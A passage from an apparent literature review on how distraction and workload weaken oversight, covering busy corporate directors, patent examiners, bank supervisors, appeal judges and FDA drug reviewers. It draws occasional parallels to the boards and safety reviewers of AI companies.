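Fich and Shivdasani call their cutoff "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because it split their directors roughly in half, earlier studies had used it, and a group of institutional investors recommended no more than two seats. A cutoff can also make small differences look large. If either of the Gannett directors with two seats had accepted one more, 60% of Gannett's outside directors would have been busy, and the board would have moved into the busy group.

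The count leaves out private companies, charities and ordinary jobs. A retired executive with three seats is busy under this definition, while a serving chief executive with one outside seat may not be. Zico Kolter's other posts would not count, because none is a seat on a listed company's board. Fich and Shivdasani also tried counting retired directors as busy only if they had six or more seats. The effect on market-to-book was almost the same, at −0.040, though less certain.

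The number of hours a seat takes can also vary. A survey cited by Cashman and colleagues found that one directorship took an average of 228 hours in 2011. At that rate, three seats take 684 hours, or about 17 forty-hour weeks. Three seats probably took less time in 1989, since directors' responsibilities have grown and Shapira and colleagues found that the size of boards has barely changed.

Cashman and colleagues tested six more detailed measures. Each started with directors who had at least three seats and narrowed the group, for example to those who served a large company, worked as executives elsewhere, sat on more than four committees, or served companies in different industries. These measures explained company value about as well as the simple count did, but none could identify a director with one seat and a demanding job. The simple count may be good enough for ranking the directors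 of listed companies, but it is of little use for assessing overseers whose other work is of a different kind.

### Committees and leadership roles

Some researchers look at what directors do on a board as well as how many boards they sit on. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, by Faleye and colleagues, linked heavy committee work to better monitoring and worse advice, using data from 10,636 firm-years between 1998 and 2006. On 57% of the boards, most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees (audit, pay and nominating).

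When the shares of a company with such a board returned one standard deviation less than average, the chance that the chief executive left rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 at other companies. This counts every change of chief executive, including retirements, so it is a looser test than Fich and Shivdasani's, which used 58 dismissals. Excess pay (pay above what the company's size, risk and performance would predict) was 4.6 percentage points lower at companies with these boards.

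When these companies announced an acquisition, their share returns were 1.5 percentage points lower than those of other buyers. Their market value was also lower, by about 2 percentage points where the business was simple and by about 12 where it was complex and managers needed more advice.

Faleye and colleagues attribute the loss of advice to directors' incentives. A director may find extra hours for a seat on another board, which brings another fee and more prestige. Another committee on the same board brings little extra reward, so the director takes the time for it from other work for that company. That time probably comes out of advising, because directors can be sued for poor monitoring.

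More recently, Gai and Cheng's *The Effect of Board Leadership Roles and Committee Responsibilities on Governance Effectiveness* looks at directors' duties across all their boards. The paper examines how well audit, pay and nominating committees did their work, using 39,610 observations, each covering one committee in one year, from more than 3,000 US boards between 1999 and 2023. Results were worse when directors held more leadership roles, such as board chair or lead independent director, and when they had more committee assignments, but better when they served on a wider mix of committee types.

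*Are Corporate Board Members Too Busy to Do Their Jobs Well?*, an article for the journal's website, advises against making one person the audit expert on every board they join. It argues that variety helps directors spread their attention and return to each task refreshed. This is surprising, because one would expect someone who reads accounts for three companies to become good at it. The pattern fits the article's explanation, but it could also arise if companies give varied assignments to their most capable directors.

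Gai and Cheng's result on the number of assignments appears to contradict Faleye and colleagues, who found better monitoring where directors sat on more committees. The results may differ because Faleye and colleagues counted committees within one company. What a director learns on a company's audit committee is useful when its pay committee sets a bonus based on profits, but much less useful at a different company.

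### Able directors and the companies that choose them

Ferris and colleagues found that directors whose companies had been more profitable held more seats and were more likely to gain another, and Fich and Shivdasani found a similar pattern. If good results partly reflect good directors, busy directors are more capable than average, and their ability can hide the harm caused by their workload.

Suppose an able director does 1.5 units of monitoring an hour and gives 10 hours a month to each of four boards, while an average director does 1 unit an hour and gives 15 hours a month to each of two. Each board receives 15 units, so comparing the boards would show no harm from the extra seats. But if the able director gave up two seats and split the same 40 hours between the other two, each of those boards would receive 30 units.

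Selection can also make busy directors look worse than they are. Research that both studies cite found that directors with several seats were more likely to gain another when the chief executive helped choose new directors. A chief executive who wants little scrutiny may prefer people with little time to ask questions. Weak monitoring at that company would then come partly from the chief executive's power, and a less busy director chosen in the same way might monitor no better.

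Fich and Shivdasani tested some of these possibilities. Companies with poor results were no more likely than others to appoint busy directors, which counts against the idea that struggling companies hire well-known directors to rescue them. Busy directors were more likely than other directors to leave after poor results, which should make the remaining busy boards look better. The link between busy boards and low company value persisted when they used busyness from one or two years earlier. But these checks cannot rule out a change that no database records, such as a chief executive gaining influence over appointments and spending at the same time.

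Fich and Shivdasani did not recommend a limit on board seats, partly because the chance to win more seats gives directors a reason to monitor well. Separating the effect of attention from those of ability and selection requires a natural experiment. Researchers have used distraction shocks, outside events that suddenly take up a director's time.

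## Natural experiments that distract directors

A distraction shock reduces the time a director has for a board without changing the director's ability or seat on it. If the director's behaviour or the company's results then change, the lost attention is a likely cause.

Researchers also have to account for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a director attended every meeting at company B last year and 80% this year, after a crisis began at company A. If B's other directors went from 100% to 95%, perhaps because B called more meetings at short notice, the crisis explains only 15 points of the 20-point fall. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. Colleagues are an imperfect comparison group because they may react to the distracted director, so some studies use directors at unaffected companies instead.

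### Events that take attention away

Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, used the widest range of events. They studied outside directors of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, from 2000 to 2013. The personal events were a serious illness or injury and a major national or international award. Events at other companies where the director had a board seat included a change of chief executive, a large acquisition, a misconduct investigation, financial distress, and results that fell behind the industry's. They counted an event at another company only if the director was an executive there, chaired the committee that had to deal with it, or served a smaller company as well.

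Directors counted as distracted for the year if such events covered at least half of it, or at least a quarter for an illness. In a typical year, 21.9% of outside directors met this test. About 71% of the cases with any distracting event involved falling share performance at another company, and even mild falls counted. Illnesses and awards made up less than 5% of the events (Stein and Zhao, 2019, *Independent executive directors*).

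Stein and Zhao studied outside directors between 1996 and 2016 whose main job was as an executive at another listed company. They treated a director as distracted when that employer's share return was in the bottom fifth of the sample. Counting board seats tends to miss such directors, and many overseers of AI companies are in a similar position.

Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, used turbulence in a whole industry. They divided companies into 49 industries and, each quarter, picked out up to ten whose share prices had become unusually volatile. A director counted as distracted if they also sat on the board of a company in one of those industries, provided that it was a different industry from the first company's. The score for each such seat is

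distraction = value of the other company / value of this company, up to a maximum of 1

and the board's score is the total divided by its number of outside directors. Suppose that a $10 billion company has eight outside directors, and one of them also serves a $5 billion carmaker. When the car industry becomes turbulent, that director scores 0.5 and the board scores 0.5/8 = 0.0625. If the carmaker is worth $20 billion, the board scores 0.125. Among boards with any distraction the average was about 0.21, which is what a board would score if one in five of its outside directors had a turbulent seat at an equally large company.

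Deaths are harder to predict than business trouble. In *Distracted directors*, Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014) studied directors who had to take on more committee work after a fellow director or chief executive died, and looked at the other companies those directors served. Some directors lost a colleague but gained no committee work, so the researchers could separate the effect of the workload from other effects of the death.

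Ljungqvist and Raff studied what happened after 43 US brokerage firms closed their research departments between 2000 and 2008, leaving about 2,200 companies with fewer analysts following their shares. The brokers were responding to the poor economics of research and had not singled out companies with bad prospects. Boards seem to have made up for some of the lost scrutiny. A year later, directors of the affected companies were 0.33 percentage points more likely to attend at least 75% of their meetings. Ljungqvist and Raff could then test whether directors who also sat on other companies' boards neglected those boards.

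Hauser (2018) studied the opposite kind of shock, in which a merger removes one of a director's seats and frees time for the rest. These directors did not choose to leave, unlike those who resigned in the research the University at Buffalo described. But Renjie and Verwijmeren point out that a director who loses a seat also loses the contacts and information that came with it. Hauser's result therefore reflects the extra time and possibly a loss of knowledge.

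### Attendance and company value

US companies must name directors who attend fewer than 75% of their board and committee meetings, which gives researchers a common measure of neglect. The table compares the four studies that report changes in attendance. The last column shows a market-to-book ratio that includes debt, except in the final row.

| Study | Source of distraction | Chance of attending under 75% of meetings | Company value |
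|---|---|---|---|
| Masulis and Zhang | Illness, awards and events at other companies | Up 1.2 points (average 2.4%) | About 2% lower when one director in nine is distracted |
| Stein and Zhao | Bad year for the director's employer | Up 0.48 points (from 1.56% to 2.04%) | 2.2% lower for each distracted director |
| Renjie and Verwijmeren | Turbulence in another industry | Up 0.2 points (average 2%) | 2.3% to 3.3% lower at the average level of distraction |
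| Ljungqvist and Raff | Another company loses analysts | Up 0.37 points | No average share price reaction |

Directors rarely attend fewer than 75% of meetings, so the attendance effects are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Even in the study with the largest effect, distraction caused only about one extra director in 80 to fall below 75%. Ljungqvist and Raff's average effect is also only weakly significant.

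The 3.8% loss of value that Masulis and Zhang report is a percentage of the ratio's logarithm. The ratio itself fell by about 2%. For the company in the earlier example, with shares worth $10 billion and debts of $4 billion, that is about $280 million, or 2.8% of the value of the shares. Return on assets fell by about half a percentage point, from a median of 15.7%.

Stein and Zhao put the estimate from Hauser's merger study at about 2% of market-to-book, close to their own. They report that Falato and colleagues found a larger effect, with share returns at affected companies 4.6% to 7.3% lower in the year after the death. In a similar test, Masulis and Zhang found only weak effects when a director's colleague on another company's pay or nominating committee had fallen ill, been injured or left without a replacement. Deaths may be more disruptive than these events, but the difference in results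 is a reason not to rely on Falato and colleagues' larger estimate.

These estimates are surprisingly large compared with those from seat counts. Stein and Zhao's loss for a single distracted director is 0.040, almost the same as the 0.042 that Fich and Shivdasani found for a whole busy board. Seat counts may understate the harm because talented directors tend to hold more seats. A sudden loss of attention may also do more damage than a heavy but predictable workload, which directors and their colleagues can plan around. Or the newer estimates may include some harm unrelated to attention.

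### Pay, dismissals and accounts

If distraction weakens monitoring, its effects should appear in the tasks that directors are supposed to monitor. Stein and Zhao found that chief executives earned 2.0% more for each distracted director, mostly in shares and options. The increase was 3.4% when the distracted director sat on the pay committee, compared with 0.8%, indistinguishable from zero, when the director did not. The difference between the two increases was only weakly significant for shares and options, and not significant for total pay.

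Distracted boards also seemed slower to remove failing chief executives. When a company's share performance fell from the 75th percentile to the 25th, the chance of a forced departure rose by 95% if no director was distracted and by 73% if one was. The difference was only weakly significant, even though the test used 571 forced departures, about ten times as many as Fich and Shivdasani had.

The effects on company accounts vary in size. Companies sometimes have to correct, or restate, accounts they have already published. In Stein and Zhao's data, one distracted director raised the chance of a restatement linked to suspected misconduct from 1.7% to 2.1%. Restatements for ordinary reasons, such as clerical errors and new accounting guidance, did not become more common. This makes the result more convincing, because a more attentive board could have prevented some of the misconduct but not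 the release of new guidance.

Masulis and Zhang used unexplained audit fees, which are the part of an auditor's bill that the company's complexity and risk do not account for. High unexplained fees tend to predict accounting problems. When the share of distracted outside directors rose from none to a third, this measure rose by 0.022, which Masulis and Zhang call large because the median is only 0.011. But the median of an unexplained remainder is usually close to zero, so almost any change looks large beside it. By their own conversion, the probability of fraud rises only from 41.99% to 42.29%. (The starting figure is far above the real rate of fraud, presumably because it comes from a sample chosen to include many problem companies.)

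The effect on audit fees came mainly from distracted members of the audit committee. Stein and Zhao found a similar pattern for accruals, the estimates in a company's accounts that managers can adjust to make results look better. For restatements linked to misconduct, though, they found no significant difference between audit committee members and other directors. They suggest that all outside directors may help prevent serious misreporting.

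### Bad acquisitions or too little activity

The studies disagree about acquisitions. Across 2,659 deals, Masulis and Zhang found that the buyer's three-day abnormal return was 0.53 percentage points lower when the share of distracted outside directors was one standard deviation (about 13 points) higher. The median return was 0.58%, so the loss would cancel most of a typical gain. Stein and Zhao found a loss of 0.27 points for each distracted director across 7,389 deals. In both studies the loss came mainly from directors with experience of acquisitions, which suggests that a company loses advice as well as monitoring when a director is distracted.

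Renjie and Verwijmeren found no fall in acquisition returns. In their data, companies with distracted boards invested less and, if anything, made fewer acquisitions. They conclude that when the board is distracted, managers choose a "quiet life" and avoid difficult decisions. Another explanation is that managers were waiting for directors to have time to approve their plans. If so, activity should have jumped once the distraction ended. Renjie and Verwijmeren compared two quarters of distraction with the two quarters after it and found no such jump, although some opportunities could have disappeared by then.

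The fall in value is better established than their explanation for it. Capital spending fell by only 0.6% at the average level of distraction, which seems too little to explain a 2% to 3% loss of value. Companies also became about 5.7% less likely to announce mergers outside their own industry, but earlier research suggests that managers often pursue such mergers for their own benefit, so fewer of them could be good for shareholders.

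Renjie and Verwijmeren also found that the loss of value was greater when a distracted director sat on the pay committee, but that membership of the audit or nominating committee made no difference.

### Which distracted directors matter most

Masulis and Zhang found stronger effects on profit when the distracted directors had joined the board before the current chief executive. Such directors owe the chief executive less and probably know the company better. Masulis and Zhang found no significant effect when the distracted directors were outsiders with ties to the company, who are poorly placed to monitor it anyway.

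Distraction also did more harm when the director held fewer than three board seats. This may seem surprising, since directors with many seats have less time to spare, but they may already have been giving each board less attention, so distraction took less away. This explanation fits the argument that holding many seats weakens monitoring, although Masulis and Zhang did not test it directly. Stein and Zhao found mixed results for busy directors.

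The loss of value was also greater at companies that outsiders find hard to understand, such as those with many lines of business or profits that analysts predict badly. AI developers are probably among these companies, since much of what a board needs to know about an unreleased model is available only inside the company.

The evidence is mixed on whether a director's distraction matters more on smaller boards. Stein and Zhao found that one distracted director reduced return on assets by 0.84 percentage points on boards with fewer than nine members, compared with 0.17 points on larger boards. Renjie and Verwijmeren also found that one director's distraction mattered less on boards with more outside directors. Masulis and Zhang, however, found clearer effects on boards with at least 11 members than on those with seven or fewer.

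Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Stein and Zhao counted distracted directors, while Masulis and Zhang used the share of outside directors who were distracted. One director is 20% of a group of five but 10% of a group of ten, so a count tends to show more harm on small boards even if the same share always does the same damage. That would explain a twofold difference in this example, but Stein and Zhao found a fivefold difference. Colleagues on larger boards may therefore partly cover for a distracted director.

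### Related companies and companies in crisis

Directors who have more work at one company sometimes do more at another too. Ljungqvist and Raff treated two companies as related if one's profits helped to explain the other's after allowing for market and industry trends, since what a director learned at one was then probably useful at the other. When one company lost an analyst, directors who sat on both boards became 0.65 percentage points more likely to meet the attendance standard at the other company if the two were related, and 0.86 points less likely if they were not. The overall fall of 0.37 points combines these responses.

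When the two companies were simply in the same industry, attendance again rose, but the increases were not statistically significant. Few directors serve two companies in one industry, partly because US competition law stops them from sitting on the boards of competitors. The evidence that related work helps therefore depends heavily on the comparison of profits.

Other studies deliberately leave out many related companies. Masulis and Zhang exclude events at major customers and suppliers, and Renjie and Verwijmeren count only turbulence in other industries. This makes the event less likely to hurt the second company directly, but it also removes many cases in which a director could have learned something useful. Their estimates apply best to overseers whose other work is unrelated.

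Stein and Zhao suggest that companies could choose directors from varied industries, so that fewer of them are distracted at the same time or while the company itself is in trouble. An AI company's safety committee would face a trade-off if it followed this advice. Members with other AI posts might have to deal with a new attack on models at every organization they serve at once, but they would also understand it better than members from unrelated industries.

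Ljungqvist and Raff also examined the distracted director's colleagues. When the shared director's attendance at the second company fell below 75%, colleagues there became 1.3 percentage points less likely to meet the standard themselves. The response was different if the second company was in crisis:

| Situation at the second company | Change in colleagues' chance of meeting the standard |
|---|---|
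| All companies | −1.3 points |
| Share price down by at least 25% over the year | +2.1 points |
| An activist hedge fund has targeted the company | +5.1 points |
| Large write-off on past acquisitions | +1.4 points |

This fits their suggestion that colleagues step in because neglect would hurt them more in a crisis. But this test is weaker than the rest of the study because the fall below 75% was partly the directors' own choice, unlike the brokerage closures. Several directors could also have missed the same badly timed meetings.

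Investors did not react to the average shock. Across 7,877 cases in which a company's director also served at another company that lost an analyst, the first company's share price changed by an average of −0.03%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Investors reacted only to larger shocks, which either affected several of the first company's directors at once or left the other company with few analysts. When a shock affected five or more directors, the first company's share price fell by 1.17% if the companies were unrelated and rose by 0.74% if they were related. Shocks rarely affect that many directors at once, and the 1.17% fall was only weakly significant. The results were similar but less precise when the other company was left with few analysts.

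### When investors are distracted too

Shareholders can vote against directors for neglecting their work only if they notice the neglect. Renjie and Verwijmeren found that temporarily distracted directors who had not missed meetings were no more likely to leave the board in the following year, even if the company had lost value. Those who had missed meetings were more likely to be forced out. Attendance is one of the few signs of neglect that companies disclose, so a director who attends without having read the board papers probably faces little risk.

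Distracted directors may also leave when a company needs them. Masulis and Zhang looked at departures within two years, excluding predictable ones such as retirements at 70 or later. A one-standard-deviation fall in the share return raised the chance of such a departure by 0.48 percentage points for undistracted directors and 1.38 points for distracted ones.

Large investors also have limited attention. Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2017) used industry shocks to study institutional investors, such as pension and investment funds, and Renjie and Verwijmeren later adapted their method for directors. When a company's institutional investors were distracted, its managers tended to make more investments that destroyed value. Stein and Zhao also cite Liu and colleagues (2017), who link distracted shareholders to weaker monitoring of companies.

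Boards are one likely route for this effect. Directors have more reason to question a doubtful acquisition when they expect investors to examine their record, and less when investors are distracted. Inattention can then pass from investors to the board, and from the board to managers. Renjie and Verwijmeren suggest that the results differ at each level because, when directors are distracted but investors are not, investors would notice a reckless acquisition but might not notice a year of inactivity.

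### Could the event harm the second company directly?

A slump in car sales distracts a carmaker's directors, but it also hurts the carmaker's steel suppliers. If one of those directors also sits on a steel company's board, that company's losses could look like the result of neglect. Renjie and Verwijmeren tested for this by separating good news in the distracting industry from bad. If business links caused the harm, good news should usually have raised the second company's value, but they found that its value fell after both kinds of news. Their results also held when they excluded suppliers, customers and the oil and gas industry, and when they looked only at companies with a single line of business.

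Another possibility is that a poor director harms both companies. To test this, Stein and Zhao created false shocks 1,000 times by moving the employer's bad years to randomly chosen other years for each director and employer, then repeating their main calculations. If poor directors were the cause, the false shocks should have produced similar harm, because weak directors would still have had the most bad years. The effects largely disappeared. This rules out a lasting lack of ability as the cause, but not a temporary lapse of judgement that affects both companies in the same year.

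Some of Stein and Zhao's main results also weaken when each company is compared with itself in other years, rather than with other companies in its industry. The loss in return on assets falls from 0.35 to 0.13 percentage points, and the results for dismissals and accruals are no longer statistically significant. The loss in market-to-book hardly changes, at 0.039.

Illnesses and awards avoid most of these problems because they have little to do with another company's business. When Masulis and Zhang used only these events, the estimated effects on profit and value were about as large as before but less statistically certain, because there were few cases.

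### Does attendance measure attention?

Attendance is a crude measure of attention. Ljungqvist and Raff collected exact attendance figures for 5,000 directors whose companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Directors who met the 75% standard attended 99.1% of their meetings on average, and those who failed it attended 62.5%, missing about six of an average 16.6 meetings a year. A record of whether directors met the standard does not show a drop from perfect attendance to 80%, or whether a director dialed in to every meeting while working on something else.

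Masulis and Zhang therefore also measured how often directors traded their own company's shares. Directors who know a company well have more reasons to trade. Among those who traded, distraction reduced the number of trades by 0.82 a year, compared with a median of two. But distracted directors may also have less time to manage their investments, so fewer trades do not necessarily mean they know less about the company.

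Attendance also changes far less than company value does. Masulis and Zhang's estimates imply that for every 100 directors who become distracted, about one more will miss at least a quarter of the meetings. But they also imply that each distraction costs a company with a nine-member board about 2% of its value, even though the distraction is temporary. Most of the harm would have to come from directors who still attend but prepare less, ask fewer questions or miss warning signs. That is plausible, but none of these studies observed it directly, and some of the estimated loss may have another cause. The evidence that distraction weakens monitoring is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the loss.

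## Workload and review quality among examiners, supervisors and judges

Patent examiners, bank supervisors and judges work through one case after another and leave a record of each decision. Their work resembles that of AI safety staff more than a director's does, and the records give researchers a better measure than attendance. In several instances, an outside event or a fixed rule cut the time these reviewers had, which let researchers study the effect on their decisions.

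### Patent examiners with fewer hours per application

A US patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. The examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments. In 2010 one examiner told consultants working for the Patent Office that this was "not enough time to do a proper job on a case".

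The office sets the hours by technical field and pay grade, and examiners in higher grades get fewer. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tracks how often individual examiners granted patents as promotions reduced their hours. The data cover more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012. For each grade, the table shows the hours allowed in one complex and one simple field, and how much more often the same examiner granted patents than at grade 7.

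| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate (points) | Rise after allowing for years of experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with authority to sign some decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
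| 14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Applications reach examiners within a technical group more or less at random, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better ones.

Promoted examiners also have more experience, higher pay and possibly less supervision. Experience is unlikely to explain why grant rates rose after promotion, because within a grade they eventually fell as the years passed. By examiners' ninth year at grade 14, their grant rate was over 5 percentage points lower than when they arrived. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build stronger rejections and that each promotion interrupts this by taking away time. Pay is also an unlikely cause, because salaries rise within a grade too. Weaker supervision is harder to rule out, because examiners in the last two rows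 of the table can sign some or all of their decisions alone. Earlier promotions bring no such authority, but supervisors may informally check promoted examiners less.

The pattern of rejections favours the explanation based on time. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than other kinds of rejection. The share of rejections for obviousness fell by 5 percentage points between grades 7 and 14, from an average of about 45%. An examiner who was merely slacking would have had less reason to cut back on these rejections in particular.

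Searching also declined slightly. The examiner finds, on average, about 55% of the earlier documents listed in a granted patent, and the applicant supplies the rest. The examiner's share fell by 5.1 percentage points over the same promotions, or 2 points after allowing for experience. That is a small change for someone whose hours have halved. Senior examiners probably search faster, and the measure is crude because it leaves out every application the examiner rejected.

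Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the additional patents were worse by looking at about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices approved 44% of these inventions. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by grade-14 examiners than for those granted by grade-7 examiners. The additional patents were therefore weaker than average, though not necessarily invalid.

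If every examiner had the hours of a grade 7 examiner, the office would grant an estimated 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. But with a fixed budget, longer reviews mean fewer reviews:

applications reviewed = budget / (hours per application × cost per hour)

An office that can pay for 200,000 hours can review 10,000 applications at 20 hours each, but only 8,000 at 25 hours, which adds 2,000 to the backlog. Frakes and Wasserman point out that managers can see a backlog much more easily than a drop in quality, so they may set the hours per application too low. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which effort moves towards whatever the employer can measure.

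Some scholars have defended short reviews because courts can cancel a bad patent later and few patents reach court. But Frakes and Wasserman roughly estimate that longer reviews would save more on lawsuits than they would add in examiners' pay. The defence also works only where a later check can undo the mistake without too much harm or expense, which may not be possible once a dangerous AI model has been released.

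### A bank supervisor that lost its staff

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank responsible for Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. Its staff supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mainly lent money for homes. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and between them they supervised nearly 500 associations. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled at most three.

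Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared lenders in this district with lenders elsewhere that had to follow the same federal rules. The move makes a good natural experiment because the main reason for it was better transport links, not the condition of the lenders.

Lenders in the district took more risk. On average, the share of their assets in riskier property investments, such as loans for land and construction, rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at lenders elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the gap had passed 7 points. Lenders in the district also grew 15% to 21% more. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly as a share of assets, which made them look safer. But it rose because they relied more on items such as goodwill, which would not absorb losses in practice. Without those items, the ratio fell by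 about one point.

The 28% fall in examinations per lender was similarly misleading, because many of the remaining examinations lasted only part of a day instead of several days.

Oil prices could also explain the increase in risk, since Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states that produced little oil but were in different districts, and found the same increase in Arkansas. They found no increase at commercial banks in the Dallas district, which were similar but had a different supervisor.

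In early 1986 other districts sent about 250 supervisors and examiners to help for six weeks. Many lenders had their first full examination in two or three years, and risk stopped growing. The visitors knew little about the lenders, so temporary staff can evidently restrain risk-taking without much local knowledge.

The estimate for failures is less direct. Kandrac and Schlusche measured how each type of risk affected the odds of failure in other districts, then applied the results to the extra risk in this one. This implies that the chance of failure rose by about 5 percentage points from a base of 26%, or roughly 24 additional failures, which would have cost the public insurance fund $5.4 billion. Failures in the district also cost about 30 percentage points more as a share of the lender's assets, with controls for other differences. One reason was delayed closure, as lenders that failed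 there were about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they closed. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reaches the same conclusions about risk, failure and delay.

The district lost knowledge as well as hours. In the year after the move, the share of trainees among its examiners was about twice the national figure. Inexperience may therefore have caused some of the damage, and hiring the same number of new people would not have fixed that immediately.

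Other evidence on supervisors is mixed. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that US banks receiving more supervisory attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. But Kandrac and Schlusche cite a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of examiners and regulators' leniency.

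With fewer people watching, supervisors missed existing problems and the lenders also created new ones. An AI company's product teams could also create new problems if they learned that nobody had time to read their safety reports.

### Appeal judges and a flood of immigration cases

In 2002 the US Justice Department set out to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. Its Board of Immigration Appeals had a fast procedure that let a single member uphold a decision without giving reasons, and the board extended this procedure to most of its work. Many of the people who lost then appealed to the federal courts. Most of these appeals went to two regional courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Their total caseloads grew by more than 40%.

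In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) examined the non-immigration civil appeals in those courts, such as disputes over contracts, discrimination and copyright. Three years into the surge, the share of these appeals in which judges overturned at least part of the lower court's ruling, or sent it back, was about 4 percentage points lower in both courts than it would otherwise have been. The share had averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth, so it fell by roughly a third. The rate in the other regional courts stayed fairly flat.

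In a similar, earlier episode, five of the Second Circuit's 13 judgeships were vacant by early 1998. Reversals fell as the vacancies accumulated and recovered after the Senate confirmed judges for four of the seats later that year. Politics does not easily explain this fall and recovery, because the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

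If judges and staff worked the same total hours, 40% more cases would leave about 29% less time for each. Civil cases may have lost less time than that, since the courts could have handled immigration cases more quickly or worked longer days. Huang's data do not include hours or show which judges or staff changed what they did.

They also cannot show that the decisions got worse, because some successful appeals before the surge may have been mistakes. Huang suggests that deferring to the trial judge could be a sensible response to overload, because an appeal court without time to study a case may introduce errors by intervening. If the trial judge is right 90% of the time and a hurried panel would be right 80% of the time, the parties are better off if the panel leaves the ruling alone, but the appeal then adds little protection.

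Litigants would have found the more lenient review hard to notice, because judges can cite the same formal standard while applying it less strictly, and the number of civil appeals declined gradually, as it did in other courts. A wave of alerts about one AI product could similarly leave a company's reviewers with less time for its other products. The company could miss the resulting decline in review quality if it checked only how well reviewers handled those alerts.

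### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six for priority drugs. *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress...*, from KFF Health News, reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. It also describes a 2008 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues that linked approvals made shortly before a deadline to later safety problems.

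The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, and Carpenter's team revised them. *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, from KFF Health News, gives both versions. In the first, 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later needed the most serious type of warning or left the market, compared with 3% of other drugs. The revised figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. The revised percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few corrections can change the ratio between the groups a great deal. Here the corrections reduced it from almost five to three.

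The two sides may also have disagreed about which approvals were close to a deadline. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's revised figures fell into that group.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the analysis contained clear data errors and omitted obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. The difficulty of the review could be one such difference, because a drug with an ambiguous trial result is likely to keep reviewers busy until the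 deadline and may also be more dangerous.

A drug approved in the tenth month has also had more days of review than one approved in the sixth. If deadlines do harm, it is probably because reviewers rush at the end or have several decisions due at once. The drug evidence is the weakest of the four sets and should carry much less weight than the patent and banking studies.

### The four cases compared

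| Reviewers | What cut their time | By how much | What got worse | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Promotion to a higher grade | Hours per application roughly halved from grade 7 to grade 14 | Grant rate 10 to 19 points higher, and weaker patents | Towards granting |
| Bank supervisors | Resignations after an office moved | Two field supervisors left for nearly 500 lenders, and 28% fewer examinations per lender | Riskier lending, with more failures and costlier ones | Towards leaving lenders alone |
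| Appeal judges | A surge of immigration cases | Caseload more than 40% higher | Reversals about 4 points lower, though possibly not worse decisions | Towards upholding the earlier ruling |
| Drug reviewers | Deadlines for decisions | Average review down from 33 to 19 months in a decade | Serious safety problems after 15% of near-deadline approvals and 5% of others (disputed) | Towards approving unsafe drugs, if the finding is right |

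The patent result is the most useful for estimating the effect of time, because the office set the hours and the same people made the decisions before and after the change. The banking result has larger consequences, but it combines the effects of lost time, lost expertise and a change in the lenders' behaviour. None of the four results gives a rate that an AI company could apply to its own staff. Even a patent examiner with half the usual hours has far longer than most people who check AI outputs.

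### Do hurried reviewers lean towards approval?

In all four cases, any errors were on the side of letting something proceed or stand. Reviewers who run out of time tend to fall back on whatever outcome the rules set for when they find nothing, so they may not be drawn to approval itself.

Suppose that 60 of 100 applications are good and 40 are bad. To depart from the default, the reviewer has to find a specific piece of evidence, and every 10 hours of work on an application halves the chance of missing it. The reviewer misses it a quarter of the time with 20 hours per application and half the time with 10.

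| Rule | Approvals with 20 hours | Approvals with 10 hours | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve unless the reviewer finds a flaw | 70 | 80 | Wrongful approvals rise from 10 to 20 |
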